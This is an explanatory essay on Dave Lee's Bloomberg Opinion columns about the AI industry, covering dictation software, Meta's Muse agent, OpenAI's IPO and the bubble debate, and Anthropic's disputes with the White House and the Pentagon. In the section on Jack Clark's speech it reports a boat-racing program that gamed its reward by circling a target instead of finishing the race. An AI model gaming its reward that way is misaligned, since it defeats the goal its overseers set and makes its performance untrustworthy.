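# Dave Lee's Bloomberg Opinion columns on the AI industry and its risks

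## Who is Dave Lee, and how does he write about AI?

Dave Lee is the US technology columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, the commentary section of the financial news company Bloomberg. He works in New York and writes about the big American technology companies. Much of his writing now covers the business of artificial intelligence, what the industry's leaders claim about the technology's dangers, and who should set the rules for it. He is not the investor and YouTuber of the same name.

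Lee spent years as a reporter before turning to opinion writing. By his own account, he was the BBC's Silicon Valley correspondent from 2015 to 2019, then joined the Financial Times to cover Amazon and other large companies, and moved to Bloomberg in early 2023. He also covered mass shootings in Las Vegas, Uvalde and San Bernardino, and wildfires in California. His interviewees include Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella and Amazon CEO Andy Jassy.

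As an opinion columnist, Lee takes a side and tries to persuade, whereas a news reporter keeps personal views out of a story. His facts still have to be right. Bloomberg explains the distinction to readers in a note under a column by his colleague Catherine Thorbecke, which describes the column as her personal view, not necessarily that of the editorial board or the company's owners. Lee has kept some of a reporter's habits, such as emailing people for comment, following up when an answer bothers him, and including the exchange in his column.

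Bloomberg shows non-subscribers only the first few paragraphs of Lee's columns. Bloomberg Government, a sister service, has a free list of headlines and dates that includes six columns from between late November 2025 and late January 2026. On his own website, Lee posts the opening of each new column and a passage he has chosen from it. Non-subscribers can read full columns in newspapers that reprint Bloomberg Opinion, including the Royal Gazette in Bermuda and the Deccan Herald in India. These papers often change the headline, so the same column can appear under two titles.

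An AI lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) or Google DeepMind. A chatbot answers questions, while an AI agent carries out tasks for its user, such as buying goods or managing a calendar. Lee has written about chatbots and agents as a user of both, and those columns are good examples of how he argues.

### The keyboard column

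In May 2026, Lee considered whether office workers should stop typing. *Don't Throw Out the Keyboard in the AI Revolution* (Lee, 2026) starts from a Wall Street Journal article by Kate Clark about start-up employees who talk to AI dictation software instead. The software turns rambling speech into usable text within seconds, and the offices have become loud. Bloomberg's head of communications, Kevin Sheekey, had just told colleagues in a newsletter that he couldn't wait for the noisy office, but Lee was less eager. Wispr, which makes one of the most popular dictation apps, was close to a funding round that would value it at $2 billion, so Lee tried writing the column with its app, but he soon gave up out of embarrassment.

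*Keep your keyboard in AI revolution* centres on an email exchange, which the Royal Gazette's reprint gives in full. By Lee's account, he had asked a tech executive, Harshith Vaddiparthy, how reliable Anthropic's coding tool was. Vaddiparthy read the email, spoke his thoughts aloud to a program called OpenClaw, had it turn them into a document, reviewed the result and sent it. When Lee asked him about this, Vaddiparthy replied that "the point of view is mine" and that OpenClaw was not inventing answers on his behalf.

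Lee responds, "Is it, though?" He grants that the thoughts began with Vaddiparthy and that Vaddiparthy approved the text, but he objects to having a machine structure them. He calls a thought spoken aloud without structure "merely a half-thought; a raw egg cracked into a cold pan", and argues that structuring it is the other half of the thinking, so a person who leaves that to a machine gives up part of the thought. Lee borrows the principle from the author David McCullough, who said that writing is thinking and that this is why it is hard.

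Lee writes that text from an AI tool tends towards the average, so everyone's prose comes out like an Ikea bookshelf. He predicts that companies will fill up with messages nobody would have bothered to write by hand, until no one is sure who decided what, or why. He also expects workers to lose the skill of writing, as drivers who use GPS lose their way around familiar places. They might lose the tools too, because the AI industry's economics are shaky, a subject he returns to in his columns on OpenAI. He thinks AI companies want workers to depend on their tools, and writes that "such dependency is the business model."

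How much of this holds depends on the difference between dictation and AI drafting, which the column blurs. A writer who dictates still chooses the words, whereas in AI drafting the program chooses them. Writers were composing aloud, hearing that a sentence didn't work and trying again, long before there was software for it. Henry James dictated his late novels to a typist, and nobody would call them half-thoughts. Vaddiparthy instead supplied raw material, and the program shaped it.

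Lee makes the distinction harder to see by mistakenly calling OpenClaw "a speech-to-text tool", which suggests a program that transcribes speech. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes it as an open source agent tool that runs on the user's own device and connects to messaging services. An agent can draft a whole document, and Vaddiparthy says this one did. The accurate description would have helped Lee's argument, because his complaint is about drafting.

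Bloomberg corrected the column. The headline of the Bloomberg Law version, dated 15 May, carries the tag "(Correct)". It is unclear what the editors changed, because the free opening of that version doesn't explain the correction and the reprint that the Royal Gazette ran three days later has no correction note. The error may have been in the description of OpenClaw. That description is still in the reprint and in the excerpt on Lee's blog, so either those copies follow the uncorrected text or the error was somewhere else.

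Vaddiparthy also has a case, because he read the document before sending it. Someone who reads a draft closely, cuts what he doesn't believe and rewrites what he only half believes does much of the work Lee wants done. But nothing makes a user do this. A fluent draft may contain reasons and connections its user never thought of, and agreeing with a sentence takes much less effort than writing one. The point of view could be Vaddiparthy's even if some of the reasons for it were not. That matters to an interviewer, who wants one person's judgement and cannot tell from the finished text which parts are that person's.

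Lee's argument is weaker when it comes to routine writing. He raises the objection himself, in the voice of someone typing up meeting notes rather than a great American novel. He accepts that in most jobs writing is not the product, and that many people find it the most soul-crushing part of the day. He answers that even dull writing keeps you thinking. That may be true, but he mostly cites people who write well and enjoy it: McCullough, Charles Bukowski, and the investor and essayist Paul Graham. He supports the claim that skills decay with an essay by Tom Slater, a partner at the investment firm Baillie Gifford, and with the comparison to GPS. But many drivers would accept losing some navigation skill in exchange for GPS. Someone with a bad wrist, or someone writing in a second language, may well think better without having to do the typing.

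His point about offices is stronger because it doesn't depend on a theory of the mind. If people can turn a mumbled instruction into a page of text, they will produce more pages, and fewer of them will be a reliable record of what somebody decided.

### Gary, Harold and Amazon

None of this makes Lee an opponent of AI products, and he can be playful about them. He wrote *How to Name an AI Chatbot That Users Want to Talk To* (2024) when Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini. He thought the new name sounded like a mid-range hatchback. He had liked Bard, which he found suitably Shakespearean for a thing that takes the work of countless others and rewrites it as its own.

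Besides making jokes, the column reports on how companies make a machine feel approachable. In the full text, which the Deccan Herald ran, Lee explains that a human name reassures people and encourages them to talk naturally. Hard consonants help a microphone pick the name out. IBM considered calling its question-answering system Sherlock but chose Watson, preferring the careful assistant to the unpredictable genius. An Anthropic spokeswoman told Lee that the company picked the name Claude partly to get away from female-sounding assistants like Alexa. Among names that aren't human names, he thinks Microsoft's Copilot is about the best possible, since a copilot is a skilled helper who won't achieve much without you.

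Lee wants the product to take on chores, and his own proposal is to call it Gary. Garys, in his telling, are mechanics, decorators and electricians, people who get a job done when you ask. He jokes that if the technology ends up destroying the world, at least the last words can be "Classic Gary". It would be a mistake to read a position on AI risk into the joke.

Two and a half years later, Lee named his own assistant Harold. It runs on Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced on 8 September 2026. Muse looks like a text-message thread but is meant to take more initiative than a chatbot and keep working for longer, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). It can use apps and websites on a person's behalf, and its launch was one of the first times a major technology company had offered such an agent to the mass market, according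 to the Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026).

In the opening of his column of 23 September, Lee calls Muse "plainly the most impressive product Meta has released in years". Harold organises his calendar, looks for bargains on Facebook Marketplace and buys things from Amazon, "with my blessing". Muse can also write and send emails, but Lee doesn't mention that job there. Read with the keyboard column, the list suggests that he is happy to let AI run his errands, as long as he approves what it buys, but objects to people having AI write for them.

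Amazon, however, did not want Harold shopping on its site. By the night of 20 September, it was showing shoppers who sent Muse there a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking its conditions of use. Lee saw this as a sign that Silicon Valley's giants would protect their entrenched advantages against agents. He argues that consumers lose if their preferred agent can't work with all the services they are used to, and that the companies will have to find ways to cooperate "or risk being forced to open up".

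The fight had begun the year before, in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser could buy from Amazon without the customer visiting the site. FitzGerald (2026), in *The Corner Newsletter*, raised a concern close to Lee's, arguing that the case would help settle whether dominant platforms may control which agents enter the market.

Amazon had its own reasons for blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and some of them concern the same consumers. The technology blogger John Gruber (2026), in *Amazon Blocks Meta’s Muse AI Assistant*, quotes the news site GeekWire as reporting that Meta never told Amazon that Muse would be shopping there, that the agent did not identify itself, and that it appeared to store customers' login details. Gruber accepts that a shop may refuse software it never agreed to, and he suspects that Meta keeps other companies' agents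 off Facebook and Instagram. But he also argues that nobody would object if he sent a human assistant to buy something on Amazon. Meta could fix the login and identification problems, which would help test Lee's reading. If Amazon still blocked an agent that identified itself and did not store login details, its motive would more likely be to protect its position.

A harder problem for Lee's argument is that Harold may not work for him. In *Get An Agent Who Works For You*, published the same day as Lee's column, Battelle (2026) begs readers not to use agents from the big platforms. John Battelle, who has long written about the search business, argues that these companies make money by turning people's attention or purchases into advertising products, so their agents will be charming but serve the company. Two days later, Azhar (2026) argued in *Your agent, whose interests?* that digital butlers,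 if they work, end up standing between their users and everything those users buy. A shopper can therefore lose out if Amazon blocks their agent, or if the agent's maker has other customers to please. Forcing Amazon to admit agents would address only the first problem.

Relations showed little sign of improving by the end of October, when Jassy was publicly unimpressed with shopping agents in general, Herrera (2026) reported in *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*.

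Lee published his second Muse column a day after the first, once Mark Zuckerberg had announced a "Tamagotchi-like" pendant for talking to the agent on the move. CNA, the Singapore broadcaster, reprinted the column as *Zuckerberg’s ‘Tamagotchi-like’ AI could be Meta’s iPod moment* (2026). In the passage Lee chose for his website, he compares Muse with the iPod, the MP3 player that ordinary people wanted, though it wasn't the first. Similarly, agents already existed and developers liked them, but Meta refined the technology and made it friendly. Lee thinks the rewards for reaching "the non-nerds" could be enormous.

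Muse reached 10 million users in the United States and Canada in about six weeks, according to *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem* by Lee's Bloomberg Opinion colleague Parmy Olson (2026). But Olson finds the public wary of agents in general. Of the 320 million trips that Uber and Uber Eats handled in the week of Halloween, agents arranged 500 food deliveries and four rides. The comparison with the iPod could still hold, because the iPod went on sale in 2001 and took about three years to become a mass-market hit.

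## What does he say about OpenAI and the AI boom?

Lee writes about Muse from a customer's perspective, but about OpenAI more like a cautious investor. He asks whether the company is well run and how much it could harm others if it isn't. Both questions stem from the possibility of an AI bubble, in which investors price AI companies and projects well above what the business can earn. Demand can be real even in a bubble. In an article about chip shares, The Next Web noted that pessimists don't really dispute the demand, but question whether it will ever justify the prices.

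### The trouble with Altman

Lee (2025) began *The Many Problems Keeping Sam Altman Awake at Night* with an interview that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave to the former Fox News host Tucker Carlson. Altman said, only half joking, that he hadn't slept well since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He worried about the "very small decisions" at OpenAI that can affect millions of people. Journalists had been reporting on mentally unwell people who turned to ChatGPT for help, sometimes with tragic results. Lee doubted that these decisions were Altman's only worry.

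By the following April, Lee saw Altman as one of OpenAI's biggest problems. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion and was heading for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The New Yorker had just published a long and unflattering investigation of Altman. Companies that go public must disclose their risk factors to investors. In *Altman Is His Own Risk Factor in OpenAI's Mega-IPO*, Lee argues that Altman is one of them, though he doubts the IPO documents will mention it. Advisor Perspectives (2026), a website for financial advisers, reprinted the column in full.

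Lee criticizes OpenAI partly over honesty. He calls Altman "highly unpredictable and prone to falsehoods" and thinks the company's promises to its safety teams were hollow. He recalls that OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023 over unspecified issues of trust, but he returned within days. OpenAI never published a full investigation. Lee also recalls a podcast on which the investor Brad Gerstner asked about OpenAI's spending commitments, and Altman snapped that he could find a buyer for Gerstner's shares.

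Lee also argues that Altman can't say no to new projects. He contrasts him with Steve Jobs, who told an audience in 1997 that focusing "is about saying no" and then cut Apple's surplus projects. OpenAI had launched a video app, Sora, and then shut it down. Its web browser had flopped, and a year after Altman announced a device with the former Apple designer Jony Ive, nobody had seen it. Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told staff to stop chasing "side quests", which Lee calls good advice if Altman will take it. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reportedly disagreed with Altman about going public in 2026.

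Some of the setbacks Lee lists don't fit this diagnosis. Google's gains or the popularity of Anthropic's coding tool might have hurt even a focused OpenAI. And OpenAI was saying no when it shut Sora, as Lee recognised three weeks later.

Lee is habitually careful about financial claims. Analysts at the bank Jefferies thought Anthropic's annualised revenue had just overtaken OpenAI's, but he warns in a footnote that they relied on selective disclosures and that the two companies count revenue differently. He expects the first true comparison to come from their IPO filings. In *Does White House Stand Between Nvidia and $50 Billion?* (2025), he called financial filings "a useful truth serum".

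### Musk v. Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it finished converting into a more conventional for-profit company, giving the nonprofit a $130 billion stake and Microsoft a 27% stake, according to Fortune (2025). Elon Musk, an early backer, sued Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft over the move away from the nonprofit model, which he called "stealing a charity". He wanted the court to reverse the move, which would have dismantled OpenAI in its current form and ruined its IPO.

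OpenAI's defence was that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit. On its website, it published a November 2015 email in which he suggested that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

Lee had little sympathy for either man. In *OpenAI Is Shedding Baggage. Now It Needs a Jury’s Help* (2026), published on 28 April as the trial opened, he compared choosing between them to choosing between "a slap in the face or a knee to the groin". In a television interview, now on Dailymotion, he explained that the baggage included Sora, which cost too much to run, and a soured deal with Microsoft that OpenAI had just renegotiated. Shedding it would help OpenAI, which expected to lose money until at least 2030, show investors that it could control costs. The trial was among the heaviest baggage left. Lee thought Musk would gain even if he lost, because the case created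 uncertainty around OpenAI's IPO while his own company SpaceX, which included the AI lab xAI, prepared to go public.

Musk did lose. Fortune (2026) reported that on 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The judge agreed, and nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose.

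In his column on the verdict (Advisor Perspectives, 2026), Lee argues that the trial may still hurt Altman on Wall Street. Five witnesses questioned Altman's honesty. Jurors heard parts of a 52-page memo in which Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, accused him of "a consistent pattern of lying". Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, had written to Altman that his leadership created chaos. Musk came across badly too, but Lee thinks investors already know what to expect from him and are "still figuring out Altman".

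Sutskever was writing to OpenAI's board and Murati to Altman himself, so it is hard to dismiss their memos as courtroom performance, even though a plaintiff's lawyers naturally look for damaging material. Lee's prediction about investors can't be checked yet, because nobody can tell how much Altman's reputation lowers the share price until OpenAI sells shares to the public. The company announced a confidential IPO filing in June but said that a listing "may be a while", according to Fortune.

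### One company's bubble

AI shares fell on the day the trial opened, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed internal growth targets and that its chief financial officer worried revenue wouldn't keep up with its expansion plans. Oracle, which was building data centres for OpenAI, fell about 3%. The chip companies Broadcom and AMD, both OpenAI partners, lost more than 4% and 5.5%. Intel, which had no direct deal with OpenAI, still fell by as much as 5%. Some of the shares recovered a little after OpenAI said it was "firing on all cylinders".

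Lee thought investors were making a mistake and responded the next morning with *An OpenAI Bubble Is Not an AI Market Bubble* (2026). In the column, whose full text is also on Advisor Perspectives, he first explains why people treat OpenAI as a proxy for AI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, faster than any earlier consumer technology product, and huge sums of venture capital followed. OpenAI looked like the leader of a new industry, so investors judged the industry by it.

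Lee then argues that this test is out of date because OpenAI's rivals have caught up. He cites the app-tracking firm Apptopia, which put ChatGPT's share of daily active users in the US chatbot market at 38.3%, down from 55.4% a year earlier. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude had benefited. Anthropic was also outdoing OpenAI with corporate customers in law and cybersecurity. If people who stop using ChatGPT move to another chatbot, OpenAI's missed targets are evidence about OpenAI rather than about demand for AI.

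Lee argues that if AI delivers the productivity gains its makers promise, other companies will gladly buy any computing power OpenAI doesn't take from its suppliers. He agrees with CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI and had said that OpenAI was a terrific partner "but not our only one". He concedes that a real cut in OpenAI's spending would have widespread repercussions, and that if the AI revolution isn't real, "that's a different question".

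Other Apptopia data supports his point about choice. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, reported that ChatGPT's app share fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. The chatbot market grew by 152% over the same period, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Lead Is Contracting as AI Competition Intensifies*. If both figures count the same daily users, ChatGPT's audience grew by about 65% while its share shrank. Blacker (2026), writing for Apptopia in July, found that a rival chatbot, Musk's Grok, had lost 28.2% of its daily US users since April, and that the casual users were leaving.

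But someone who drops ChatGPT for the free version of Gemini pays nothing towards a data centre, even though the switch shows that people still want chatbots. OpenAI's suppliers are safe only if its rivals earn or raise enough to take over its orders. Lee's evidence on corporate customers is therefore more useful than the app figures, though he gives no numbers for it.

### The suppliers' problem

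Lee conflates two ways in which OpenAI's troubles could matter to other companies. They might be a sign that demand for AI is weakening, or they might directly harm firms that OpenAI owes money or has promised business. He deals well with the first, and Intel is his best example. The second applies to Oracle, whose shareholders could accept the whole argument about Gemini and Claude and still have good reason to sell on hearing that a major customer might struggle to pay.

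OpenAI's infrastructure plan came to $1.4 trillion, according to *Understanding the AI Bubble*, well above the $852 billion at which investors valued the whole company in April. Suppliers have to build before they get paid, often with borrowed money. If OpenAI pulled out, a supplier could look for another tenant, as Lee suggests, but it would still owe loan payments in the meantime. OpenAI's other suppliers would be trying to fill their own empty data centres at the same time, which would push down the price of computing power. The most likely tenants are the other AI labs, which depend on investors who would have just seen the best-known lab break its promises.

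The companies are also tied together as investors. The journalist Derek Thompson points out that Nvidia and AMD buy stakes in companies that buy their chips, while Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and also earns cloud revenue from it. He adds that many companies use separate legal entities to keep the cost of data centres off their balance sheets, which makes it hard for outsiders to know who would bear a loss. Lee acknowledges this "circular financing" in his column only as an excuse for nervous investors, but it is also a reason for them to be nervous.

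Lenders' exposure grew after he wrote. The Information reported that in August 2026 Nvidia lined up half a dozen financial firms, including Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, to finance $500 billion of AI infrastructure purchases.

Investors had begun to distinguish OpenAI from other AI companies before Lee urged them to. Fortune (2025) reported that by December 2025, a group of shares connected to OpenAI had risen 74% that year, while a group connected to Google's owner, Alphabet, had risen 146%. One investor in that report was worried about the debt and circular deals around OpenAI, which Lee's argument about rival chatbots does not address.

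### Nvidia and the chipmakers

Chip stocks fell sharply that summer without any trigger from OpenAI. A fund that tracks 30 chipmakers hit a record on 22 June and had lost 20% by mid-July, with Intel down about 33%, according to Axios' *Investors blink on the AI trade* (2026). Investors were again worried that the spending on AI might not last. Yet Fortune (2026) noted that the leading chipmakers were reporting strong earnings and customers still faced shortages. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he didn't expect a bust.

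In late August, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for $12.9 billion. Lee's 3 September column is headlined "Nvidia's $13 Billion Hugging Face Deal Is a Bargain Hedge". A hedge is an investment that pays off if a bigger bet goes wrong. Nvidia's bigger bet is on AI labs, in which it had invested nearly $50 billion (Estrada, 2026). If free, open models improve enough, those labs could lose customers, but developers would still need chips to run the models. Ynetnews' *Nvidia’s next AI play* explains the purchase as protection against that outcome.

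Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) quotes an analyst who sees the deal as more aggressive than a hedge. Several of Nvidia's largest customers, including OpenAI and Google, are developing competing chips. More competition among models would make them cheaper and leave more of the industry's profit with Nvidia. Lee's colleague Olson (2026) objects that Hugging Face, which had been one of the biggest champions of spreading power over AI more widely, was about to give Nvidia more of it. She could be right even if the deal is a good hedge, since a deal can be shrewd for Nvidia and bad for everyone who depends on it. It will take longer to learn whether $13 billion was a bargain, because Nvidia doesn't expect to complete the purchase until the first half of 2027.

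After AI companies had called for a slowdown in development, Lee addressed the fear that chipmakers' shares would suffer in a 15 September column. On whether AI companies would still need all those data centres, he wrote, "The answer is yes. And then some." There is a good case for this, because an AI lab that stops training more powerful models still needs chips to run the ones it has, and it needs more as usage grows.

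The headline, "Chipmaker Stocks Will Weather Any AI Slowdown", goes further because it is about shares. Chip shares had just lost a fifth of their value in July, while customers were queuing for chips. If investors have already priced in years of rapid growth, a slowdown could hurt shareholders even with every data centre full.

Lee sounds surer here than he did in the spring. In early April he asked whether artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most tasks, was "even possible", and at the end of that month his case for the suppliers was conditional. In May, in the keyboard column, he thought the industry's economics were shaky. He may not have changed his mind, since chipmakers can profit for years from customers who lose money. But they can't do so forever, so his confidence in them must depend on someone eventually making AI profitable.

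### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI

In his May column, Lee used Anthropic as the example of a rival that investors might prefer to OpenAI. Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI with a valuation of $900 billion. By 1 June, according to Fortune, it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and filed confidentially for an IPO.

In April, a report that OpenAI had missed targets pushed down even Intel's stock. A month later, investors still valued Anthropic above OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. That fits Lee's view that OpenAI's troubles were specific to the company.

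A pessimist could reply that Anthropic's valuation is part of the bubble. The valuation also doesn't settle the question about suppliers, because a company that misses its targets can keep paying its bills as long as investors fund it. Oracle's shareholders would find out how right Lee was about other buyers only if OpenAI stopped paying.

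## Does he believe AI companies when they talk about safety?

Anthropic overtook OpenAI while warning the public about the technology it was selling. Lee doubts OpenAI's promises on safety but has been more sympathetic to Anthropic, most clearly in two columns about its fights with the Trump administration. He began the second by suggesting that we can test whether a company means what it says by looking at whether it has to give anything up for its values.

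### Sacks and Clark

In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), he compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. But when we turn on the light with AI, he thinks, we find "a real and mysterious creature". He calls himself an optimist because he expects the technology to go very far, but he is also "deeply afraid" because the people building it don't fully understand it.

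Some of Clark's reasons are specific. He says Anthropic's latest model sometimes acted as though it was aware of being a tool, and AI systems were already writing some of the code for their successors. He also recalls a video game that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. Researchers had trained a program to steer a boat and rewarded it for a high score. It never finished the race because it could score more by driving the boat in circles and hitting the same target, even though the boat repeatedly caught fire.

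David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", responded on X by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company shapes rules to serve itself and burden its rivals. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

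Lee spoke to Clark by phone and published *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025) the day after Sacks's post. Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing" and that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He also asked whether Sacks had published any plan for the federal regulation he said was needed, according to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* (2025).

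Bloomberg's coverage traced Sacks's post, which it called an "outburst", to SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to be more open about their models and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the law publicly. OpenAI said it could "live with" the law, but only after it had passed.

Bloomberg tagged the headline of Lee's column "(Correct)", but the free opening doesn't show what the editors changed. Sacks's words, at least, match those Pietsch (2025) reported the day before in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

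Sacks disputed the column. He denied that the administration was targeting Anthropic over its principles, and said the company had chosen to "position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). Amodei answered by listing ways the company had cooperated, including praising Trump's AI Action Plan and offering Claude to the federal government for $1.

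Anthropic could gain from the rules it supports. It already publishes test results for its models, so a disclosure law would burden it less than it would a more secretive rival. But that rival would probably be another large AI lab. Clark favours thresholds that protect start-ups, the companies Sacks said he was worried about. Supporting one California bill hardly makes Anthropic responsible for what other states do.

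Other critics make the opposite complaint. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic consistently opposes regulation that would slow every company down. Both complaints could be right, since a company might support light rules it already meets and resist heavy ones. It might do so because its leaders are moderates, or because that is good for business.

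The accusation of fear-mongering is weaker. Clark and Amodei wrote about the boat years before Anthropic existed, when they had no chatbot to sell. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), Albergotti thought that dismissing safety talk as a commercial tactic was convenient for people who want faster AI development. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) pointed out that Sacks and others on the White House AI team came from the technology industry, so he also had his own interests to explain. Two months later, in *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House* (2025), Lee was "leaning sharply" towards the view that the administration's AI policy was "simply Silicon Valley First".

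### The fight with the Pentagon

Lee's second column, *Anthropic Should Stand Its Ground Against the Pentagon* (2026), appeared on 24 February, the day Amodei was due to meet Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. "They say your values aren't truly values until they cost you something," Lee began, and he thought this might happen to Amodei that day.

The Pentagon wanted its contractors to accept any use of their products for "lawful purposes", according to The Contrarian's *Trump and Hegseth Want AI Without Rules*. Anthropic insisted on two limits, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic and the Department of War* describes as no mass domestic surveillance, and no weapons that strike without a human involved until the technology is ready. In his statement on the discussions, Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But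 he argued that in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values, and that it was not yet reliable enough for some uses.

At the meeting, officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that could lead defence contractors to drop it too. They also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to make the company supply its technology, as Purnell reported in *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a danger to the military and the other treats it as essential. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, gave the company until 5:01 p.m. that Friday. In a post quoted in Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake*, he wrote, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions.

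Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, made a better case for the government. In remarks reproduced in *Anthropic and the DoW*, he argued that elected and appointed leaders must have exclusive control over technology embedded in the military, and that the Pentagon can't trust a system a private company could switch off. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, raised the same worry by asking whether Anthropic's admirers would applaud if Elon Musk limited military use of his satellites according to his own politics.

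That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a poor reason to punish Anthropic. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (not Dave Lee) made this point in reply to Lewin, saying the government could just not renew the contract. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* defends the company's refusal as a matter of freedom of contract and conscience. Mowshowitz adds that both limits were already in the contract the Pentagon had signed. The Contrarian notes that no US law restricts the development of autonomous weapons, so a promise to obey the law would not have replaced the limit on weapons. The Pentagon's own policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which could mean that a person approves each strike or only sets the broad plan.

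Anthropic held out, and about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, the Washington Examiner reported. The government later labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic then won a preliminary injunction, which restrains the government while the case continues. In *AI #162*, Mowshowitz called the judge's opinion "scathing".

Amodei visited the White House in April to make peace, according to PJ Media's *Anthropic Wants a Reset. Trump Should Think Twice* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *AI #165*, thought relations were improving, partly because of Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Relations worsened again in June, when the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models and the company shut off access to them. By August, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks and Amodei were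 arguing about regulation again, and Sacks dismissed a proposed AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. The injunction had given Anthropic some protection but did not settle who decides how the military may use a private company's AI.

### What the cost can show

Lee's test makes sense. Any company can publish a statement of principles, so the statement doesn't help outsiders tell whether the company is sincere. An expensive refusal does help, provided a cynical company wouldn't have made it, but it is hard to work out how expensive the refusal was.

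*A cookie for Dario* (Dash, 2026) argues that refusing the Pentagon was "almost" an easy decision for Amodei, because it let him keep his employees happy, protect Anthropic's reputation and concentrate on its main market, businesses. Understanding AI similarly argues that Anthropic didn't need the Pentagon's money and that its reputation for safety helped it recruit leading researchers. Losing staff by giving in might have hurt the company more than losing contracts by refusing.

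But Dash published on the day of the deadline, before anyone knew how far the government would go. The government threatened much more than the loss of one contract, and it carried out some of those threats. Anthropic still prospered. Its valuation, which Purnell put at $380 billion in February, had more than doubled by June. Amodei had to decide without knowing this would happen, so the refusal is still fair evidence that he and his colleagues cared about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

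It is not evidence that they would put safety first when building more powerful models. Anthropic had said in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy that it would delay AI development that might be dangerous. On 24 February, the day Lee's column appeared, it announced that it would no longer do so if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It explained, in a passage Purnell quotes, that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, while talk of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".

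By Lee's standard, this looks bad. A company with a comfortable lead can delay at little risk, but one in a close race could lose customers and investors. The new policy therefore drops the promise to delay in the cases where keeping it would hurt most. It also leaves Anthropic to judge whether its lead is big enough.

Anthropic's leaders could hold this position sincerely. If a cautious lab stops and a reckless one carries on, the world may be no safer, and the reckless lab will have more influence over what comes next. But a cynical lab could say the same thing. Every lab that believes it is the careful one could also use this argument, and they could all keep going while wishing the others would stop. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (2026) doesn't claim to know whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than others.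 But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

Even if Anthropic's fears about its models are sincere, its engineers could still fail to control them. Conviction can also make a company harder to restrain. Ben Thompson, in his newsletter Stratechery, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively, and even to challenge the US government. Outsiders need to test the safeguards to know whether they work.

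### Doom marketing

Critics who suspect that Anthropic profits from its warnings call this "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) explains as hyping products "as so good that they're bad".

Lee's colleague Parmy Olson made a version of this charge in June 2023, in *We should worry more about AI's creators than AI itself*. She argued that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound enormously powerful, which appeals to businesses rushing to buy AI. She said it also draws attention away from present-day problems such as bias, privacy and the use of copyrighted material, where regulation might hurt the companies. Her example was DeepMind, whose founders had talked openly about the dangers of AI while successfully raising money from investors. The warnings didn't scare those investors off, but the example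 doesn't show that they were the reason for the investment.

Her second point was that AI companies would rather the public worried about a distant apocalypse than demanded transparency. This fits Anthropic less well than the companies she had in mind, because Anthropic backed a transparency law and Clark has urged people in his essay to "force us" to publish data on jobs, mental health and the behaviour of AI systems.

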